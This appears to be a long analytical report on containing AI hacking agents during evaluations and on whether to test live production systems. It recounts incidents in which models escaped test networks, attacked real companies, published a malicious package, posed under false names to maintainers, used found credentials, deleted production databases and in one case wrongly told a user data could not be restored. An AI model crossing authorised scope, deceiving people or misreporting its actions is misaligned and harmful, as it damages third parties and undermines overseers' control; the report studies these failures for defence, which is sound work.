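On 20 July, OpenAI began by blocking all outbound traffic from the affected research workloads. It cut off their access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. It also deleted the private network links between those workloads and the web cache.

OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk workloads from direct or transitive internet access. At most, these workloads can use a service that supplies cached internet content for particular jobs. Other research workloads can fetch live content through that service only if OpenAI approves the individual case. Besides its two layers of network isolation, OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still contact.

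OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that these changes are meant to ensure that compromising one workload or one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. This is a better standard than requiring every service to be up to date, because it accounts for flaws that nobody has found. iximiuz Labs, a site that teaches about containers, similarly concludes in *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that limited network access quickly becomes full access. OpenAI's statements are better evidence of its intentions than of how the new barriers would perform under attack.

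The changes made the research environment less useful. OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving its new Astra model were still waiting to move to the stricter environment. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great but gave no figure for the network changes alone.

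OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The pause is a poor measure of how much network isolation disrupts training, because OpenAI had a second reason for it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had judged that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone.

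Cutting off a shared service can also recreate the conditions that led to the trouble. The agents that first wrote to Artifactory in May were working on tasks that depended on files they could not get. If an evaluator only removes the package store, more tasks will lack something they need, and more agents will look for a way to get it. Wang and colleagues let their agents install packages from a short list of approved sources and fetch the tools for building V8, and blocked everything else. A sealed version of the same test would need all of that software in place before the agents start. The evaluator should therefore test the setup of every task inside the sealed environment first, and fix or withdraw any task that fails.

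The payroll company can do this more easily than OpenAI could. It has fifty agents and one kind of task, so it can install the software in the virtual machines beforehand and leave out the package store. If an agent reports that a tool is missing, someone can add it and start a new run the next day. OpenAI had many different workloads whose needs changed constantly, which made a shared store attractive.

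## Keeping the agent on authorised targets

Closing the routes through shared services limits where an agent's traffic can go, but an approver still needs to know which of the remaining reachable systems the agent may attack. This matters most in a penetration test, where some live systems have to stay reachable.

### Reach, instructions and authorisation

Suppose the payroll company's managers have agreed to a test of its file store and nothing else. The agent's prompt is to find a way to the salary records, and the agent can contact the file store, the company's mail server and the bank's payment service over the network.

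The agent's access, its operator's instructions and the owners' authorisation don't cover the same targets here. The agent can reach the mail server and the prompt doesn't rule it out, but nobody has authorised an attack on it. The company could authorise one because it owns the server, but it could not authorise an attack on the bank, which belongs to somebody else.

An agent can find out which systems respond, but nothing on the network shows which owners have agreed to testing. If the prompt leaves this unclear, the agent has to guess. In 2026, agents from several developers guessed wrong and attacked systems whose owners had not agreed.

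### The incidents at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six used environments from the testing company Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and, falsely, that it had no internet access. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

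Accounts differ on why the test environment had internet access. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the environment had internet access for realism but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a statement from Irregular that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". If Axios' source is right, a technician could have checked every setting against Irregular's own plan and found nothing wrong. A developer and its tester therefore need one written description of what the network allows, and someone has to test the network against it.

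The most serious damage was to a real company with almost the same name as an invented target. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found the real company. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. Three other runs attacked the same company.

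In all four runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. Anthropic later reopened the saved run at various points and asked the model whether it had authorisation, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover it.

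While attacking an invented company, Claude Mythos 5 harmed real organisations it had not set out to target. A company document told new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. It took more than a thousand actions trying to open the necessary accounts, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

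Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the vendors' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

An unreleased research model went beyond its authorised target after the environment shut that machine down at 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model looked elsewhere, found the internet and tested whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed nearby machines were other competitors' exercises and broke into one company's system. Near the end it saw the name of a real company, wrote that this was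 out of bounds and stopped.

Anthropic at first found that stop encouraging. But when it replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic also missed some transcripts in its first search, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, gained administrative control and read one person's personal information. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range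 of work and reported no other case as severe.

### Other developers, one supplier

Other developers' models also reached real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website whose address matched an invented target's name, again after a prompt that said there was no internet access. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular let Meta's Muse Spark model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Willison also reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says Gemini stopped each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

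EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) adds a case involving Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and attributes it to an overly broad allowlist (a list of permitted destinations). It argues that treating these incidents as one repeated failure leads to misunderstanding them. That is right about OpenAI's escape, which required an unknown software flaw, and about Moonshot's allowlist, but the Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google cases at Irregular all involved that same supplier.

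When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since joined the list, but all four developers used the same testing company, so their incidents are closer to one piece of evidence about containment than to four. The incidents are better evidence about the models, which came from different developers and still attacked real companies once they could reach them.

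### AISI's open internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

The most serious incidents were attempts to plant malicious code in a public software project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, Mythos 5 mistakenly treated the project as connected to its task. It proposed a change containing the code, invented a second person to vouch for the change and emailed the maintainers under false names. A maintainer rejected the change. Meanwhile, a suspicious member of the public had run the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but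 says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. OpenAI reports that the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and that it put a server holding attack files on the open internet. The server never worked as intended.

The agents had a partial test scope. OpenAI says the prompt named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites the technical report in noting that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools doesn't include permission to deceive strangers. AISI had relied on safety training to give the models the same understanding.

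In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the test scope. That would push an agent to look outside that scope, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also strayed in runs where they had everything they needed.

### Two rates that cannot be compared

Anthropic's first count gives a rate of 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 0.004% of runs. AISI's gives 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%, roughly 1,900 times higher. The two figures measure different things, so this does not mean that AISI's tests were 1,900 times more dangerous.

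The largest difference is that every AISI run had open internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it. In a great many of those runs, the model may have had no reason to look for access.

The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. AISI's total would be much smaller by Anthropic's standard.

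AISI's figure depends heavily on which models it tested. Since one GPT-5.6 Sol run accounts for two of the actions, the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the five other models. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

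The fourth incident showed that Anthropic's figure is probably too low, even by its own criteria. Adding the seventh run to the numerator would not correct it, because that run came from transcripts outside the original search.

Neither rate is useful for predicting the next test, because over 1,000 runs one implies 0.04 incidents and the other 82. An approver would learn more from a few closely watched runs of the same model on the same task in a sealed copy of the environment.

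### Operational error, misbehaviour or both

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. It argued that its models mistook real systems for simulated ones because they had been told they had no internet access. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It also says the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them carry on, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

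There is a good case for blaming these break-ins on operational error. A sealed network would have prevented all of them, and the models used basic techniques on whatever they could reach. The models were also told in the prompt that they had no internet access, which was false and bound to mislead them. A model that trusts its prompt has reason to take a convincing website for part of a simulation.

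But Anthropic's experiments show that the false statement can't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the PyPI run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% during the run. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

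The AISI case supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though nobody at AISI had told it that it had no internet access. This evidence is only suggestive, because AISI is unsure how far the model understood that the outsiders were real.

A model's actual beliefs are harder to establish. Anthropic used tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, there was an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false explanations.

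Training offers a partial explanation. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed, and now considers that omission a mistake. In a mock exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated test scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the software running the exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour and the models were correct when they called it a simulation.

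Both explanations are therefore true. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting causes into three groups: the agent's system (such as its training data), its context and its reasoning. The PyPI case involved all three. The open network made the attack possible, the false prompt made it easier to excuse, and a more careful model would have stopped.

Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and staff. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

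For an approver, the two causes differ mainly in who can remove them. The owner of the environment can close the network before the run, but only the developer can retrain the model. Least is known about the habits of unreleased models, which are the ones that most need testing.

### How far clear instructions help

A clear and accurate prompt might seem enough, given how much harm a false one did. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's preliminary finding of a more than hundredfold drop.

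The comparison changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it can't show the effect of the instructions alone. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the software and prompt of ChatGPT in one place and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" by that much, which describes a favourable result that may not be typical, and doesn't give the starting rate.

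Even a hundredfold drop in attacks on outside systems may leave too many. Suppose agents attack outside systems in 20% of runs (an invented figure). The reduction would bring this down to 0.2%, which over 1,000 runs still means two expected incidents and about an 86% chance of at least one.

Anthropic's replays isolate the effect of instructions more clearly. In the shared-name case, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Proof that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's own system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firm note from the operator cut the figure to zero. The model had already identified the company as real, so the missing information was a clear statement about permission.

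Instructions also become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the top of the prompt would be thousands of turns old by the end. The operator's software should therefore repeat the limits throughout the run.

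Giving the research model a command to end a broken task without penalty, provided it gave a valid reason, worked unusually well. When Anthropic replayed the model's run with this command added, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing every time. The Opus 4.6 incident shows that such a command has to work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is misconfigured and the agent does have access, the instruction still forbids using it, whereas the claim is false and leaves open whether the agent may use it.

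Every run should have good instructions, since they take little effort to write and clearly reduce the risk. They can't replace a closed network, because Mythos 5 crossed stated limits in most runs of the mock exercise and AISI's agents had a list of forbidden systems.

### Writing the test scope

Long before AI agents, security testers had a standard document for recording authorisation, called the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes it in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008). The document lists the systems that testers may examine and those they must leave alone, and sets out the schedule, permitted methods, contacts and what happens if something goes wrong. Once the responsible managers have signed it, the testers can carry out the listed activities without asking again.

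The guide is written for human testers, who know without being told that they shouldn't invent a colleague or publish malicious software. For an agent, the document has to state these prohibitions and name the control that enforces each limit, because signing it doesn't restrict what the agent's commands can do. The document for the payroll company's test of its file store might look like this.

| Part of the test scope | The company's entry | What enforces it |
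|---|---|---|
| Named systems | The file store, at two listed addresses | A firewall that blocks every other address |
| Excluded systems | Payroll, the bank and the cloud provider's own systems | The same firewall, and credentials that those systems reject |
| Forbidden actions | Changing files, contacting people, opening accounts, publishing anything | Read-only permissions and no route to the internet |
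| Time limits | 09:00 on Monday to 17:00 on Wednesday | Firewall rules and credentials that expire on Wednesday at 17:00 |
| Contacts | One person at the company and one at the tester, on call throughout | A test call before the start |
| If the agent is stuck | Report the obstacle and stop | An exit command that somebody has tried |

The prompt should contain the same limits in plain words, and whoever approves the run should compare the two documents line by line, checking that the prompt covers actions as well as systems. AISI's prompt listed systems but included little about actions, and the agent's actions were the worst part of what followed.

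The operator should check that the task can be solved within the test scope and that the target will stay available throughout the run. The research model's target became unavailable before its run ended.

### Enforcing it at the network

The firewall has to surround the whole exercise, including the targets. The research model got online by routing its traffic through the target machines, which had internet access. A check run only from the agent's machine could have missed that route.

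The list of permitted destinations should give exact addresses, not ranges. In a cloud, the next address may belong to a stranger, as it did in that run. Providers also reassign addresses, so the owner should keep each target's address reserved until the test ends, even if the target goes down.

Hosting companies often put hundreds of customers' websites behind a single IP address. The firewall can't block the other sites at that address without also blocking the target, so the owner needs a proxy that checks which site each request is for.

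Invented companies should have domain names that cannot exist outside the exercise. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that no registry will sell. If the invented companies in Irregular's exercises had used only these endings, no real company could have had the same address. This would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because an agent might still have searched for the company's name and found a real company.

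Anthropic now asks its testing partners to run cyber evaluations with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the environment. Partners must verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test try to break out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

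Some tests need the internet, and AISI now requires a justification each time access is allowed. Before permitting a site, the owner should check whether it accepts contributions from the public. An agent that can reach a code-sharing site to download tools can also open an account there and write to its users. Copying the tools into the test environment beforehand is safer.

A firewall can't judge what the agent does to a system it is allowed to reach, so the limits on its credentials still matter.

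### Whose consent counts

Somebody with authority over a system has to agree to an attack on it. For a shared system, more than one party often has to agree, and a customer can't agree on behalf of the others.

The payroll company rents its file store from a cloud provider. It can authorise a test of its own files, accounts and settings, but not an attack on the provider's software for running the store or on another customer's files on the same hardware, even if the route to them starts inside its own account. The Azurescape researchers took such a route. An agent authorised by only one customer would have to stop at the edge of that customer's virtual machine and report what it had found.

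Large providers publish standing rules so that customers don't have to ask before each test. Under AWS's penetration-testing policy, customers may test their own resources on a list of permitted services without prior approval, but they may not test AWS's own infrastructure or the services themselves. The policy also bans attacks that flood a system with traffic, which would affect other customers, and requires approval for tests that use command-and-control software, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. An offensive agent may well set up such software unprompted, so the company should either get approval first or block it. Providers revise these policies, and the version in force on the day of the test applies.

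Other owners are easier to forget. The company's payroll software may run on the vendor's servers, a supplier may have a permanent connection into the network, and employees may use their own phones for work. Each of these needs its owner's written consent or must go on the excluded list.

Public services have owners too. GitHub, the code-sharing site that AISI's agents used, confirmed that some of their activity broke its terms of service. AISI could authorise attacks on its own range, but it could not consent for GitHub or for the volunteers whose project the agent tried to corrupt.

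### The law when an agent strays

Being able to reach a system is not a legal defence for accessing it without authorisation. It is harder to say whether anyone commits a crime when an agent breaks into a system that its operator never meant it to touch.

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Both offences depend on a person's state of mind, so the agent's written reasoning matters mainly as evidence of what its operator could have known.

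An operator who believed the network was sealed can argue that they intended access only to invented machines. A prosecutor could reply that the operator told an agent to break in, set no limits and so intended whatever access followed. The UK Act gives the prosecutor's argument some support, because the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. But the Act also requires the operator to know that the access was unauthorised, so an operator who was honestly mistaken about the network probably did not commit the basic offence.

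The closest US precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-spreading program that did far more damage than he intended. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that the law required proof that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. An evaluator whose agent leaves a range they believed was sealed is in a better position than Morris, who meant his program to enter other people's computers. An evaluator who knowingly sends an agent against an outsider's system could not use the fact that they expected less harm as a defence.

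Open internet access makes the operator's legal defence harder. The operator knows the agent can reach real systems, and since the summer of 2026 can hardly claim that an attack on one was unforeseeable. Foreseeability matters most in a civil negligence claim, where the injured company has to prove carelessness but not intent. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent the company from suing. The agent can also reach companies in any country, so foreign law may apply.

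Anyone who sees from the agent's output that the target is real and lets the run continue can no longer claim they were mistaken about the network. The test scope should therefore specify who has the authority to stop the run, and establish that doubt about who owns a target is sufficient reason to stop.

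## Deciding whether to test live production systems

A hospital can own its booking system, authorise a test in writing and still be wrong to let an offensive agent attack the system while patients are using it. The hospital also has to judge whether a live test would find enough flaws that a test on a copy would miss to justify the harm it might do.

### The case for testing the live system

Intruders attack the live system, and any copy differs from it. Some weaknesses come only from how the live system is set up, so testing a copy can miss them.

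Intruders attack production systems, and test copies differ from them, if only because production keeps changing after someone makes the copy. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) argues that manual testing can't keep up with how fast organisations now change their services, and a copy that people update by hand has the same problem.

The university test by Lin and colleagues gives good evidence that some weaknesses are found only in the real configuration. Several of the worst findings were factory-set passwords on the consoles that administrators use to control servers remotely. Someone building a copy of the network would probably have left these out, because anyone who knew about them should already have changed them. The human testers gave up on one console because its encryption was so old that modern browsers could not open it, but ARTEMIS, which worked without a browser,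 got in.

Artificial tests can also hide differences between agents. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 solved 48.6% and a simpler agent, CyAgent, solved 45.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance. On the university's network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4, the lowest score in the ranking. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) uses a deliberately "messy" environment because of similar doubts about artificial ones.

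All this supports testing the real configuration, but that doesn't always require the live system. An exact copy of the university's servers would have had the factory-set passwords too. The case for testing the live system is strongest when a copy can't include the weakness, for instance because it is in a connection to a supplier's system or on a machine everyone has forgotten.

### Where OpenAI and AWS agree

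In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argues that production environments change too fast for occasional checks. Security gaps appear through human error, or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. OpenAI urges organisations to have their own agents continuously try to break the security rules that matter most in production. One such rule might be that nobody outside the payroll team can read salaries.

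AWS considers it a mistake to run penetration tests directly against production AI agents without controls on the test scope. If a tester tricks a production agent into sending an email, a real customer may receive it. The attack text may also stay in the agent's memory and change how it treats later users. AWS recommends testing in a separate environment that resembles production closely enough to give valid findings but doesn't let attacks reach real resources.

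The two positions are compatible because AWS objects to missing controls and OpenAI doesn't ask anyone to go without them. An organisation can let an agent explore freely in a copy of the production system, then check production only for the weaknesses the agent found. A fixed script that a person has read can often do the production check. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, measure a system's autonomy by how much of the variation in its actions depends on what it observes during the run, and note that greater autonomy makes runs harder to reproduce. A fixed script scores zero on this measure, so its behaviour in production is much easier to predict than an agent's.

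They still differ on how often to test. If each agent run against production had a 1% chance of causing an outage, the owner might accept one run a year, but weekly runs would have a 41% chance of causing at least one outage over the year. Continuous testing of a live system therefore suits narrow checks that can't change anything. OpenAI's plan for automated testing covers its research environments, and OpenAI is still working towards making that testing continuous.

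### Which harms the owner can undo

| Harm | How a test could cause it | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Scans overload a service, or failed logins lock people out | Usually within hours, but the missed work may matter |
| Changed data | The agent edits records to prove that it can | Only if someone notices and knows the old values |
| Deleted data | The agent clears a database or a disk | Yes, back to the last backup that survives |
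| Exposed personal data | The agent copies real records into its logs or sends them to outsiders | No |
| Messages to real people | The agent triggers an email or a text | No, though the owner can send a correction |
| Actions in other systems | A changed record triggers a payment or cancels an appointment | Sometimes, if someone catches it in time |

A test can expose personal data even when everything goes to plan. If the agent reads a patient record, that record usually goes to the model developer's servers. *Your Autonomous Pentest Agent Might Be the Biggest Vulnerability in Your Network* (jfmaes, 2026) compares this to hiring a contractor who has signed no confidentiality agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) recommends masking personal data in prompts, logs and reports, and getting a clear data retention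 policy from the vendor. Testers have to mask the data before it reaches the model, because masking only the final report leaves the original records with the model's developer.

### Two trials on live networks

The university test is the better documented of the two. It covered 12 subnets (blocks of network addresses). Each professional received an account with a student's permissions and had up to ten hours of active work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten. The cheaper of its two versions cost about $18 an hour and the stronger one $59, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals did. It once mistook a redirect back to the login page for a successful login.

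The rules for the agents covered actions as well as addresses. Unsafe actions were any that could cause an outage, lock accounts, permanently damage data or deceive people. The observers, computer science students trained by the university's IT department, could stop the agent, its machine or its network connection. They saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from few runs. The ranking includes five agent runs. If each had a 45% chance of causing harm, all five would still be harmless about one time in 20. The study also included 20 shorter trials, each aimed at one known weakness. Including those trials lowers the 45% to about 11%. The IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if defenders had blocked them.

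The scoring also rewarded risk. A tester who exploited a weakness earned points for the difficulty of finding it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who only confirmed it earned the points for finding it minus a fifth of the points for exploiting it. Before any points for severity, a weakness rated 4 on both earned 8 points if exploited and 3.2 if only confirmed. This is a reasonable way to rank skill, but on a live system the owner often learns enough from confirmation, and exploitation adds most of the risk. An agent there should have no incentive to go further than it needs to.

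The security company Sophos ran the other trial on one of its own networks. In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found*, McKerchar describes how the red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, gave attack tools to a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw. Claw Times dates the account to 9 April 2026.

The team chose an older production network on Sophos's premises. Most of the company's critical workloads ran elsewhere, in isolated cloud environments, and the team could watch and restrict traffic on the older network more easily than in a modern cloud system. The team had not tested the network for some time, which improved the agent's chances of finding something. The 23 findings are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would find on a regularly tested network.

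The agent mapped Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, in three hours instead of three days. The three hours don't include preparation, and the team spent most of its time building the agent's safeguards. The team wrote the agent's procedures itself, restricted traffic in both directions and had a person approve some steps. One worry was that an agent told only to make the network secure might seize control of it, encrypt everything and discard the key. McKerchar reports that the agent stayed within its limits throughout.

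Neither account mentions damage, but organisations have little reason to publicise a test that broke something, and they may not notice the damage. In one of the incidents at Irregular, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations when it first disclosed the three break-ins, and neither had detected anything. Nobody had authorised those attacks, so they are evidence of what an agent can do to a live system, but not of how often a supervised test goes wrong.

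### Coding agents that deleted production data

An agent can wreck a production system without being told to attack it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their production ones.

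In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment. According to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one had permissions over the whole account. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately.

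The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use the backups when it needed them. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

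More cases followed in July 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how the model mistakenly ran destructive software tests on a developer's live database, clearing it. Another user lost almost all the files on his computer. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the file deletions mostly happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

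OpenAI had measured this tendency before release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on a test of avoiding accidental damage to a user's data, slightly below the older GPT-5.5's 0.88. The test deliberately puts the user's work in the agent's way, so the score doesn't mean that the model destroys data in 17% of ordinary tasks.

These cases show that an agent can do serious damage if it has a powerful credential, misunderstands its task and can call a function that deletes things immediately. An offensive agent may be more likely to find such a credential because it searches for them on purpose. Cursor deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds with a single request, too fast for observers like those at the university to read the request and stop it.

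These cases don't show how often a penetration test would cause such damage. Many people use coding agents, and the press reports the disasters, not the uneventful runs. Coding agents also need permission to make changes, whereas an offensive agent can often start with a read-only account.

### Four ways to run the test

| Test | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
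| Copy with invented configuration and data | Flaws in the software | Wrong settings, forgotten machines | Loss of the copy |
| Copy with real configuration and invented data | Wrong settings and excessive permissions as well | Recent changes, weak passwords, connected systems | An attack through a real credential or connection left in the copy |
| Limited live test | Weaknesses in the system as it is today | Anything that takes a forbidden action to prove | A short outage or exposed records |
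| Unrestricted live test | Most of what an intruder could find in the same time | Weaknesses the agent fails to recognise | Permanent loss of data and harm to people |

A copy of the production system with its real configuration is usually the best place to start, but someone first has to replace every working password and live system address in the configuration files. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, which gave no protection because it found a token that worked in production.

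Replacing the passwords also hides any that were weak or reused, but the owner can check for those separately with an ordinary program instead of an agent.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* warns that instructions planted in data could turn a testing agent against unintended targets. Invented data contains no such instructions.

Some researchers are trying to make copies of production systems a standard part of testing. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) proposes using a digital twin, a working replica of the target, to make exploitation less risky. Lin and colleagues, who tested a live network, plan to build replicas that researchers can attack repeatedly.

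### An illustrative choice for a hospital

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital's booking system stores patients' appointments and sends reminders by text message. The hospital thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious weakness in the software, a 10% chance of one in the configuration and a 5% chance of one that only a live test could find. An intruder has a 20% chance of exploiting any such weakness within a year, which would cost the hospital $5 million, so each weakness that exists has an expected cost of $1 million. Multiplying by the chance that it exists gives $200,000 for the software weakness, $100,000 for the configuration weakness and $50,000 for the one that only a live test could find.

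Unrestricted agents find 80% of the weaknesses present in whatever they test. A limited live test finds 60%, because proving some weaknesses requires a forbidden action. A test that goes badly wrong costs the hospital $2 million. The chance of this happening is 0.5% for a test on a copy with the real configuration, 2% for a limited live test and 10% for an unrestricted live test.

The hospital could also test the copy first, then run a short live test that finds 60% of what the first test missed and has a 1% chance of causing serious harm.

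| Option | Loss avoided | Cost of the test | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, everything invented | $160,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Copy, real configuration | $240,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Limited live test | $210,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Unrestricted live test | $280,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Copy with real configuration, then a short live test | $306,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | $231,000 |

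Doing both is the best option, but the live stage adds only $31,000 in value. It would not be worthwhile if its chance of serious harm rose above about 2.5%. The university's 25 harmless runs can't rule out a chance of 11%, and the hospital would need nearly 120 harmless runs in a row to rule out 2.5% with the same confidence.

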